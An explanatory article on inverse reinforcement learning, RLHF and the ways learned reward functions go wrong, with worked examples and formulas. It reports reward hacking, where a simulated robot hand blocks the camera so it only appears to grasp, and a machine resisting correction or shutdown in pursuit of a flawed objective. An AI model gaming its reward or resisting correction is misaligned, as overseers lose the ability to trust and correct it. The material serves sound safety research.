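# Errors in inverse reinforcement learning and approximate value learning, and their effect on the safety of learned objectives

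## What it means for a machine to learn an objective

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which a machine learns what people want from their behaviour or judgements, instead of being given a hand-written goal. Its best-known formal version, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), takes a record of someone's actions and infers a goal that would explain them. The field grew out of a practical problem in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a higher numerical score. People have to write the rule that produces the score, and they are bad at it. This rule is called the reward function, and it stands for the goal.

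### Why written goals go wrong

In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), researchers from the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic trained a simulated care robot to scratch a patient's itch. The robot scored well on the simulator's built-in reward function, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Nothing had malfunctioned; the robot could press that hard and still score well.

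One could blame a careless simulator, but the literature on self-driving cars makes that harder to believe. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, took reward functions that researchers had published for training cars and put them through a simple test: does a trip that ends in a crash halfway score higher or lower than leaving the car parked? They could do the sum for nine papers. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher. The other two did little better on a finer test, because none of the nine demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. (One of them came from a racing video game, so road standards are unfair to it.)

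These experts did badly because a reward function for driving has to capture in one number the trade-offs among progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, comfort and the interests of everyone else on the road. Anything the designer forgets gets a weight of zero. Eight of the teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had tuned them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. That procedure checks a reward only in the situations the designers happened to try.

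A language model asked to write a reward function from a description of the task may not produce the intended reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tested this approach on pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing and highway driving. Rewards written from an extremely detailed description of the true reward were often no closer to it than rewards written without one. Learning the reward from comparisons between pairs of imagined outcomes worked far better, though a known reward function or a language model made those comparisons, not people.

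Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the best-known advocate of value learning, concludes from failures of this kind that people can seldom state an objective completely and correctly outside the laboratory. Yet AI research has mostly built machines that pursue a fixed objective. If that objective were slightly wrong, a capable machine would also have a reason to resist correction, since being corrected would interfere with achieving it. Russell proposes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It would start out uncertain about what those preferences are and treat human behaviour as the evidence.

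Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* argues for learned objectives because a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", however poorly the program matches what its makers meant. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* starts from a more practical problem. It is hard to write down how a driver should weigh competing considerations, so the machine learns from demonstrations by someone who can drive, which are fairly easy to get.

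### A towel-folding robot in symbols

The rest of the subject needs a small vocabulary. Take a household robot that folds towels.

- A *state* $s$ is a complete description of the situation at one moment: how the cloth lies, where the grippers are, what else is on the table.
- An *action* $a$ is something the robot can do next, such as pinching a corner.
- The *transition function* $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Cloth is slippery, so a pinch might lift the corner 80% of the time and miss it otherwise.
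- The *reward function* $R(s, a)$ gives each step a number saying how good it is.
- The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one.
- A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that says which action the robot takes in each state, possibly at random.

Together with a starting state (or a probability for each possible starting state), the first five make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. To solve an MDP is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

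$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right)$$

A written reward that leaves out something the designer cares about can make the wrong behavior optimal under this formula. Suppose the robot earns 1 at the moment the towel is folded and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A careful fold that finishes at step 10 is worth $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35. A quicker fold that sweeps the towel across the table and knocks over a cup of coffee finishes at step 9 and is worth $0.9^9$, about 0.39. The best policy therefore spills the coffee. The designer didn't intend to treat the coffee as unimportant, but because $R$ leaves out the cup, knocking it over doesn't reduce the reward.

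IRL starts from an MDP without its reward function $R$, written MDP\R. The learner has the states, the actions, the transition function and a record of what a person did in each state she visited. Andrew Ng and Russell introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as that of "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". The next section covers how algorithms do this. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans point out in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL that this setup already assumes a lot of information. When someone parks a car, a computer can log every state and action, and a simulator can supply the transitions. A YouTube video of two pilots provides none of this, so a program would first have to work out what the pilots were doing.

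Finding a reward is harder than copying the person's movements, but copying, or imitation learning, works only as long as the situation stays the same. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with a parallel tradition in economics and gives the example of Denmark's tax on new cars. The tax had long been among the highest in the world and had hardly varied, so past behaviour alone was a poor guide to what Danes would do if it fell. Economists estimated what car owners wanted and used this to compute responses to tax rates that nobody had tried. A robot with the right reward could likewise work out how to fold a towel twice the usual size.

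The same scheme covers language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the text so far as the state, the next word or word-piece as the action, and the model as the policy. The transition function appends each action to the text. These four pieces are easy to fill in, but the reward is missing because no rule defines what makes an answer helpful. Developers have to get the reward from data about people.

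### Krueger's questions about almost-right values

Nobody expects a learned reward to be perfect, so the effects of its errors matter. *Risks from Approximate Value Learning*, a short post by AI researcher David Krueger on the forum LessWrong, defines approximate value learning as a method that learns values well, but not well enough for safety. The resulting system behaves well most of the time and does useful work, but it has a non-trivial chance of developing dangerous instrumental goals, meaning subgoals such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown that would help with almost any final goal. Krueger therefore counts it as an existential risk.

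Krueger's definition applies to a towel-folding machine that gets the creases right but has a small chance of doing something terrible. A machine that always gets the creases slightly wrong is inaccurate but harmless, so the definition doesn't cover it. A commenter objected that every solution is approximate, since a machine that computes sines is only correct to some decimal place and a badly drawn digit may be neither clearly a 5 nor clearly a 6. That's true, but inaccuracy alone doesn't meet Krueger's definition.

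Krueger first considers how good approximate methods would affect AI research and deployment. They would open up tasks whose goals are hard to specify, such as grasping an object smoothly, and might draw mainstream researchers into value learning. They might also encourage developers to use reinforcement learning for jobs that engineers would otherwise leave undone or do with safer but clumsier methods. Krueger describes how a robot with a rare catastrophic flaw could pass a year of safety tests.

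The useful half of the definition already describes real products. Google Maps learned a reward for routes from 110 million trips, and Rawat and Rust report that this improved route quality by 16–24%. They know of no larger published real-world use of IRL. The dangerous half hardly applies to Google Maps, because a route planner has very little scope for instrumental goals.

Krueger then asks what a partly aligned system would do. It might fail dramatically, as in an example Krueger borrows from Eliezer Yudkowsky, where an AI tiles the solar system with tiny smiley faces. It might fail rather mildly, like an AI that doesn't understand the pleasure of eating. Krueger thinks a more significant mild case would be a system that has not learned all human values but handles its uncertainty about its goal sensibly and is corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or switch it off.

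The post has no data and settles neither question. It also does not explain what determines whether the result is smiley faces or bland food. Much of the answer depends on where in the process the error occurs.

### Where the error gets in

Suppose the robot watches a woman who folds her towels in thirds only because her shelf is narrow. If the robot has no information about the shelf, it will infer a reward for folding in thirds, which is an error in the *inference* of the goal.

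The robot then sees fifty more towels folded in thirds. Its probability for the wrong theory climbs towards 1, although none of the new towels had any bearing on the shelf. When the woman buys a wider shelf, a learner that is 60% sure of the theory has a reason to ask her what she wants now, but one that is 99.99% sure has almost none, even though both have the same best guess.

The robot then optimises the learned objective. Suppose the learner scores towels by how flat and sharp-edged they look, which fits every folded towel it has seen. Starching a towel stiff may well score higher than anything else the robot can do to it. The learned score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true one. It works for ordinary towels and fails only when the robot searches hard for the highest score.

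Something similar happened in a 2017 experiment described in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour. People compared short video clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, and a program learned a reward from their choices. The people saw the hand from only one angle, so the learned reward depended on whether the hand looked as if it had a grip. During training, the hand learned an easier way to look like that, which was to move between the camera and the object. The researchers fixed this case by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

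The three are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes and because each affects how much harm the others do. Better data or a better account of the woman's habits would fix the inference. A wrong guess may lead to only one badly folded towel if the learner is unsure of it and optimises it weakly, but the same guess, held with certainty and optimised hard, is the kind of case that worries Russell. A trained system may also fail to adopt the reward used in its training and pursue something else, even where that reward was right. Better value learning would not fix this separate fault.

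### Bob the smoker

Inference seems relatively easy to check, because we can compare the learner's predictions of what the person will do next with what the person does. This would eventually reveal many errors, but Steinhardt and Evans describe one that it would not.

Bob has smoked for years and would continue even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or thinks he would relapse anyway. One theory is that he values smoking. Another is that he doesn't, and smokes because he is addicted. Both predict that he smokes. The theory that he values smoking also predicts his behavior correctly across a wide range of imagined situations, including the one with the treatment, so testing it in more situations doesn't rule it out. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard IRL would miss a person's true values even with unlimited data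 of this kind.

The theories lead a machine to different actions. An assistant that takes smoking to be one of Bob's values has a reason to offer him cigarettes at odd moments. Most people would not want it to, and Steinhardt and Evans argue that holding back would not be paternalistic, because the assistant would not be imposing someone else's values on Bob.

People use what they know about addiction to choose between the two theories. To make the same choice, a learner needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's goals produce their actions. The usual assumption, which Rawat and Rust find in both IRL and its counterpart in economics, is that people choose actions to maximise their expected reward given what they believe, apart from some randomness. Under that assumption, a lifetime of smoking is strong evidence that Bob likes it.

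One possible solution is to give more weight to some choices than to others. If people who think longer, consult experts or try out the options tend to make choices closer to their real values, a learner could aim to predict what Bob would choose after such reflection. Steinhardt and Evans take the idea seriously but think that turning it into a practical and safe algorithm is a hard open problem. Someone would also have to specify which of Bob's choices count as reflective, because his behaviour isn't labelled.

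## How goals are inferred from behaviour, step by step

To infer Bob's values from his cigarettes, a learner has to assume something about how values produce actions. The earliest IRL method makes the simplest assumption, that the person always takes the best action. Later methods allow for mistakes, and instead of a demonstration, some need only someone's judgement of which result looks better.

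### Ng and Russell's inequality

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the case where the learner knows what the agent does in every state and assumes this policy is optimal.

A cat can lie on a sunny windowsill or a rug. At each step it can choose either place, and it always chooses the sill. Suppose the reward depends only on where the cat is. Starting on the sill, the cat collects $R_{\text{sill}}$ at every step, for a value of $R_{\text{sill}}/(1-\gamma)$. Starting on the rug, it collects $R_{\text{rug}}$ once and then moves to the sill, for a value of $R_{\text{rug}} + \gamma R_{\text{sill}}/(1-\gamma)$. The cat's policy is optimal if the first value is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to $R_{\text{sill}} \ge R_{\text{rug}}$.

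The general case works the same way. Write the reward as a vector $R$ with one entry per state. Let $a^*$ stand for whatever the agent does in each state, and let $P_{a^*}$ and $P_a$ be the tables of transition probabilities for that action and for some other action $a$. The value of the agent's policy is the vector $V$ that satisfies $V = R + \gamma P_{a^*}V$, so $V = (I-\gamma P_{a^*})^{-1}R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on average, meaning $P_{a^*}V \succeq P_aV$. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

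$$(P_{a^*}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a^*})^{-1}R \succeq 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

The symbol $\succeq$ means the inequality holds in every state. $R$ is the only unknown, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities in $R$.

Too many rewards satisfy it, including a reward of zero everywhere. Ng and Russell therefore add two preferences. The agent's action should beat the next-best action by as much as possible, and the rewards should be small, with most of them zero:

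$$\max_R \; \sum_s \min_{a\neq a^*}\big(P_{a^*}(s)-P_a(s)\big)(I-\gamma P_{a^*})^{-1}R \;-\; \lambda\lVert R\rVert_1$$

Here $P_a(s)$ is the row of the table for state $s$, $\lVert R\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second preference counts. The solution must satisfy the condition above, and no reward may exceed $R_{\max}$ in absolute value. This is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly and reliably.

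For the cat, the quantity to maximise is $2(R_{\text{sill}}-R_{\text{rug}})-\lambda(|R_{\text{sill}}|+|R_{\text{rug}}|)$. If $\lambda$ is below 2, the solution is $R_{\max}$ for the sill and $-R_{\max}$ for the rug. If $\lambda$ is above 2, both rewards are zero. The inferred aversion to the rug comes entirely from the preference for wide margins, since nothing the cat did indicates that it hates the rug.

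Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, prove that $\lambda$ always has such a threshold and suggest setting $\lambda$ just below it. They tested the programme on a grid of 256 squares, giving it the optimal move for every square. The reward it returned had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 would be a perfect match up to scale and a random reward would score about 0. The best policy for the recovered reward matched the original policy in 94% of the squares.

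Few people can supply a complete and optimal policy. When the behaviour is far from optimal, the programme is likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out a softer version that lets an observed action fall short of an alternative but penalises each shortfall.

### Matching what the driver does

Abbeel and Ng need less information, and they try to produce good behaviour rather than recover the true reward. The input is a set of recorded journeys and a list of *features*, measurable properties of a state such as the car's lane or whether it has just hit something. They assume that the driver is trying, perhaps unsuccessfully, to maximise a reward that is a weighted sum of these features, $R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$.

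For any policy, the learner can estimate how much of each feature builds up over time, with the usual discounting:

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\right)$$

Abbeel and Ng call this vector the policy's *feature expectations*. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, then the learner's value under the expert's reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, for any weights of length at most 1.

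The algorithm gets there by a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

The output is a collection of policies. The designer can pick one by inspection, or a computer can mix them to match the expert. Abbeel and Ng prove limits on the number of rounds and demonstrations needed, and both limits grow with the number of features but do not depend on the number of states. If the features miss part of the true reward, the loss is at most proportional to the size of that part. This guarantee is strong if the features omit a slight preference for smooth roads, but much weaker if they omit the safety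 of pedestrians.

One researcher drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions above all, and the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. The inverse reinforcement learning algorithm reproduced all five. It put a weight of about −0.08 on collisions for the nice driver and +0.23 for the nasty one. These weights make sense, but the theory guarantees only the policy, whether the driver is careful or reckless.

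### Turning choices into odds

Neither method indicates how sure the learner should be. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) computes a probability for every candidate reward instead of picking one. It does this from observed state–action pairs and a *prior*, which is how plausible each reward was before the learner saw anything.

They assume Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

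$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a',R)}}$$

$Q^*(s,a,R)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The noise parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks good actions. At $\beta=0$ the choice is completely random, and a very large $\beta$ means almost no mistakes. Given the observed choices $D$, Bayes' rule then updates the prior:

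$$P(R\mid D)\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_i P(a_i\mid s_i,R)$$

A walker is at a junction, with a café to the left and a park to the right. The learner starts with a probability of 1/2 that she wants the café and 1/2 that she wants the park. The place she wants is worth 1 to her, and the other is worth 0. In this example, $\beta = 2$.

If she wants the café, she turns left with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, about 88%. If she wants the park, she turns left only by mistake, with probability $1/(e^2+1)$, about 12%. A left turn therefore multiplies the odds for the café by $e^2$, about 7.4. Left turns on three days multiply them by $e^6$, giving about 403 to 1. A right turn on the fourth day would lower the odds to about 55 to 1.

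Much of that confidence comes from the designer's choice of $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same three left turns give odds of only about 4.5 to 1.

The inferred reward also depends on the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Laplacian prior, which is sharply peaked at zero, for problems where most states hardly matter, and a prior with peaks at high and low rewards for problems with a few goal states. They also prove that Ng and Russell's method, given a fully known optimal policy, returns the single most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, so the penalty on large rewards in its linear programme amounts to an assumption about what agents want.

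The Bayesian method returns a distribution over rewards, and the robot has to use it to choose a policy. Ramachandran and Amir show that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the best one for the *average* reward under the distribution. The robot at the junction should therefore act on the average value of the café and the average value of the park. This result doesn't cover the case where the robot can also ask the walker. The spread of the distribution would matter there too.

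The tests used random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and simulated experts that either had not finished learning or planned slightly too few steps ahead. The Bayesian method got closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's did, and its policies lost less reward.

### Whole routes instead of single turns

Feature matching has a gap when the expert makes mistakes. Many different mixtures of policies can then match the expert's feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng give no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose one. Among all the probability distributions over paths that match the observed feature totals, take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is otherwise as spread out as possible. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

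$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $\zeta$ is a path, $f_\zeta$ holds its feature totals, $\theta$ holds the reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely.

The algorithm searches for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. It adjusts each weight by the difference between how much of the corresponding feature the drivers used and how much the current weights predict. If real drivers use more motorway than predicted, the motorway weight goes up. When the differences reach zero, the predicted features match the drivers' and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. When actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

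This looks like the Boltzmann formula from the junction, but it applies to entire paths. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road at first and then split. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model gives 50% to the first route, because it treats the fork at A as a choice between two equally good roads, and 25% to each of the others. If the roads are two-way, the action model can give different probabilities to the same routes in reverse. A learner that uses the action model would interpret the same driving habits differently depending on where the roads fork.

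Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of each road type and the number of hard left turns. They then predicted 7,403 trips not used in training.

| Model | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the route correct |
|---|---|---|
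| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Boltzmann choice at each turn | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum entropy model did best by a statistically significant margin, but it beat the Boltzmann model by only 1.5 percentage points on the first measure. The test also covers only what the drivers did, not why they did it.

### Judging instead of demonstrating

All of these methods need someone who can do the task. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in the body of a simulated robot whose joints differ from a human's, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a reward function on such judgements.

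A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them. A neural network $\hat r$ predicts a reward for each step. If $\hat R(\sigma)$ is the total predicted reward over clip $\sigma$, the model of the person's choice is

$$\hat P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

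This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores gives the probability that one side wins. A gap of 2 gives 88%, as it did for the walker who wants the café. Chess ratings use the same idea.

Training adjusts the network to minimise a loss over all the recorded comparisons:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)}\Big(\mu(1)\log\hat P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)+\mu(2)\log\hat P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\Big)$$

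Here $\mu(1)$ is 1 if the person preferred the first clip, 0 if she preferred the second, and one half for a tie. If the network gave the clip she chose a probability of 88%, the loss from that comparison is about 0.13. If she chose the other clip, the loss is about 2.13, so surprising answers change the network much more. Christiano and colleagues also assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

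The robot practises to raise its predicted reward while people compare clips of its latest attempts and the network learns from their answers. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a backflip. People judged less than 1% of what the robot did. Asking people for comparisons throughout training helped stop the robot from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward, since new comparisons could correct the network as the robot's behaviour changed.

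OpenAI later applied the technique to text, first for continuing and summarising passages and then for InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. In this form, it became widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers used it for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The usual procedure has three stages:

1. Developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and train it further on good responses written by people.
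2. People compare responses to the same prompt. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to give each response a score, using the same kind of loss as above. It typically starts as a copy of a language model whose last layer the developers replace with one that outputs a single number.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce responses with higher scores.

The third stage usually maximises

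$$\mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big)-\eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term measures how far the model $\pi$ has moved from the model $\pi_0$ of the first stage, and $\eta$ sets the price of moving. Without that term, training could push the model towards text quite unlike anything that people compared, where the scores are least reliable.

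### A written reward as evidence

A reward function written by hand also reveals something about what its designer wants, and *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats it as an observation to interpret. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only lawns and paths in mind, so her reward doesn't account for lava. When the robot later encounters lava, it may drive straight in if it follows the reward literally.

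Inverse reward design needs three inputs: the written reward, a set of rewards that Alice might have meant, and a description of the environment she wrote it for. It assumes that she was likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour *in that environment*, judged by what she really wants. With $\tilde w$ for the written weights, $w^*$ for the intended ones and $\tilde M$ for the training environment, the assumption is

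$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,w^*\cdot\tilde\phi\big)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ holds the average feature totals of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in $\tilde M$. The parameter $\beta$ now describes how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a distribution over what she meant.

The lawns and paths contain no lava, so a reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour there. The robot therefore learns a good deal about grass from Alice's choice but stays uncertain about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this uncertainty with cautious planning, and in their simulations the robot goes around the lava. If the towel robot used the same method and its designer had tested the reward only on empty tables, it would treat the value of a coffee cup as unknown, not as zero.

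This caution also makes the robot avoid harmless things that its designer didn't consider. The method also relies on the robot knowing which situations the designer had in mind. If the robot wrongly believes that Alice tested her reward near lava, it will take her not mentioning lava to mean that lava is acceptable to her.

### Models of people, and shortcuts in the arithmetic

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that every IRL algorithm needs a behavioural model, as in Bob's case. Learning from the clips also needs a model of how a person judges them, and learning from Alice's rewards needs a model of how she writes them. Feature matching needs an assumption about behaviour too if its weights are to be read as the driver's *goals*, namely that the driver's behaviour serves those goals. Its guarantee holds even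 for a clumsy expert, but covers only copying the expert's behaviour.

Exact inference also usually takes too much computation. To compute the probability of one action under one candidate reward, the learner needs $Q^*$, which means working out the best policy for that reward. It would have to repeat this for every candidate, and there are usually infinitely many. Inverse reward design takes even more computation, because the formula also sums over every reward that Alice could have written, with a planning problem to solve for each. Steinhardt and Evans note that most IRL work therefore approximates the Bayesian calculation.

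The approximation that takes the least computation is a *point estimate*, a single best-fitting reward. Ng and Russell's programme, maximum entropy IRL and an ordinary RLHF reward model all produce one. At the junction, the answer would be "café", with no probability given. Christiano and colleagues trained several networks on different samples of the comparisons and used their disagreement as a rough measure of uncertainty when choosing which clips to show. They call this method crude, and it made the results worse on some tasks.

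*Sampling* keeps more of the distribution. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves through the space of rewards in small random steps. It accepts or rejects each step based on how probable the new reward is relative to the current one, so that in the long run it visits each reward in proportion to its probability. Only ratios of probabilities matter, so the algorithm doesn't have to compute the sum over all rewards. It also keeps the current best policy and updates it when necessary, instead of starting from scratch at every step. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the computation for each step by moving through action values instead of rewards. This also makes sampling possible in continuous spaces, where a robot's position can be any number.

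*Variational methods* choose a family of simple distributions, such as bell curves, and find the member closest to the true one. They are often faster, but they can't represent a shape outside the family. If the evidence suggests that the walker either loves the café or loves the park, a single bell curve can cover only one of these possibilities or put much of its weight between them, on rewards that would mean she doesn't care much either way. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that its sampler captured the distribution over rewards better than AVRIL, a variational method that was previously the leading one for continuous spaces.

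Faster computers and better samplers reduce the errors from these shortcuts, but they can't fix errors in the behavioural model. The odds of 403 to 1 at the junction involve no approximation, but they are wrong if the walker turns left because the road to the park is closed.

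## Why the same behaviour fits many different goals

Suppose the road to the park is open after all, and the learner has the right model of how the walker makes choices. Even unlimited observations of her would not identify her reward function, because other reward functions predict the same choices with the same probabilities. This problem is called *partial identifiability*.

The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under it, so it meets Ng and Russell's condition whatever the person does. Assuming Boltzmann rationality excludes this reward, since someone with nothing to gain would choose at random, but many other rewards still fit the behaviour.

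Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much the reward can still vary once we know how people behave, assuming they make noisy choices of roughly this kind. A grid with 100 squares and four moves per square has 400 unknown rewards, one for each move in each square. Behaviour provides only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each square must add up to 1. That leaves 100 free numbers, one for how good it is to be in each square, counting everything that follows. Cao and colleagues prove that for any values assigned to the squares, exactly one set of rewards produces both those values and the observed behaviour. The choices show how good a move is overall, but not how much of the benefit comes immediately and how much later.

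### Changing a reward without changing the ranking

Skalse and Abate work out which changes to a reward preserve the ranking of all possible policies from best to worst, and find three kinds. They write the reward as $R(s,a,s')$, since it can depend on the state $s'$ in which a step ends as well as on the starting state $s$ and the action $a$.

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Doubling all the rewards doubles the score of every policy, so the best policy is still the best.

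*Potential shaping*, which Ng and two colleagues introduced in 1999, gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along any path, the potential of each state after the first is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so the two terms cancel. Only the starting state's potential remains, and it is the same for every policy.

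Suppose a robot must fold a towel twice and receives a reward of 1 for the second fold, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Shaping this reward with a potential of 1 for the half-folded towel and 0 for every other state gives a new reward of 0.9 for the first fold and 0 for the second, with penalties of 0.1 for each step the towel stays half-folded and 1 for unfolding it. Folding the towel in two steps earns a discounted total of 0.9 under both rewards. A robot that maximised the new reward would still fold towels properly, even though someone reading that reward might think the goal was a half-folded towel.

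*S′-redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. The pinch that lifts the corner 80% of the time might earn 1 for a lift and 0 for a miss, for an average of 0.8. It might also earn 0 for a lift and 4 for a miss, since 20% of 4 is also 0.8. Outcomes that never happen can have any reward.

Skalse and Abate prove that these are all of them. Two rewards rank the policies of an environment in the same order if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. (Adding a constant to every reward also preserves the ranking, but it is a case of shaping in which all the potentials are equal.)

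If a person is Boltzmann-rational with a known noise parameter, her behaviour determines her reward up to shaping and redistribution. It also reveals the reward's scale, because she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Perfectly optimal behaviour reveals less. If a walker always turns left to the café instead of right to the park, her choice shows that she prefers the café, but not by how much. The rewards that fit her behaviour all have the same best policy, but they can assign very different values to the other options.

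### Cotton towels and silk ones

This ambiguity matters little if the robot works in the environment where it learned, because all the rewards that fit the behaviour have the same best policy there. Skalse and Abate call the ambiguity unproblematic in this case, as long as the behavioural model is right.

Two rewards that fit the same behaviour in one setting can lead a robot to act differently in another. Suppose that on cotton towels a slow pinch and a quick pinch both lift the corner 80% of the time. A reward of 1 for a lift and a reward of 4 for a miss then fit the same behaviour, because under either reward both pinches earn 0.8 on average. On silk, a slow pinch succeeds 90% of the time and a quick one only 50%. The reward for lifts now favours the slow pinch, by 0.9 to 0.5, while the reward for misses favours the quick one, by 2 to 0.4. A robot that learned the reward for misses from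 cotton would pinch silk quickly because that makes it miss more often.

The robot could still be unsafe if the cloth changed less. A reward of −199.2 for a lift and 800.8 for a miss also averages 0.8 on cotton. If the slow pinch improved from 80% to 81%, its average under this reward would drop to −9.2. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the usual behavioural models, any change in the transition function, even in a single state, removes the guarantee. Rewards that fit the old behaviour can then rank policies in the new environment so differently that their distance is 1, the maximum on a scale from 0 to 1. Potential shaping does no harm when only the transition function changes, but it can cause the same failure when the discount factor changes.

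These are worst cases. A learner whose prior favours small rewards would be unlikely to choose −199.2 and 800.8, but only because of that prior, not because of anything it had observed. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) also gives conditions under which a reward learned from one expert does transfer to slightly different environments.

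Asking for comparisons instead of demonstrations doesn't remove the problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several rewards can fit even unlimited comparisons. For example, adding 5 to the reward for every step doesn't change the difference in total reward between two equally long clips.

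### Watching people in several environments

If the learner had also watched the person fold silk, it would have seen her pinch slowly and could have rejected the reward for misses. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if a reward depends only on the state and action, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines it except for an added constant, which affects no decision. On the grid of 100 squares, behaviour in a second environment supplies another 300 numbers, making 600 to determine 400 rewards. Two people with the same reward but different discount factors can serve as well as two environments, because the more patient one gives more weight to later rewards.

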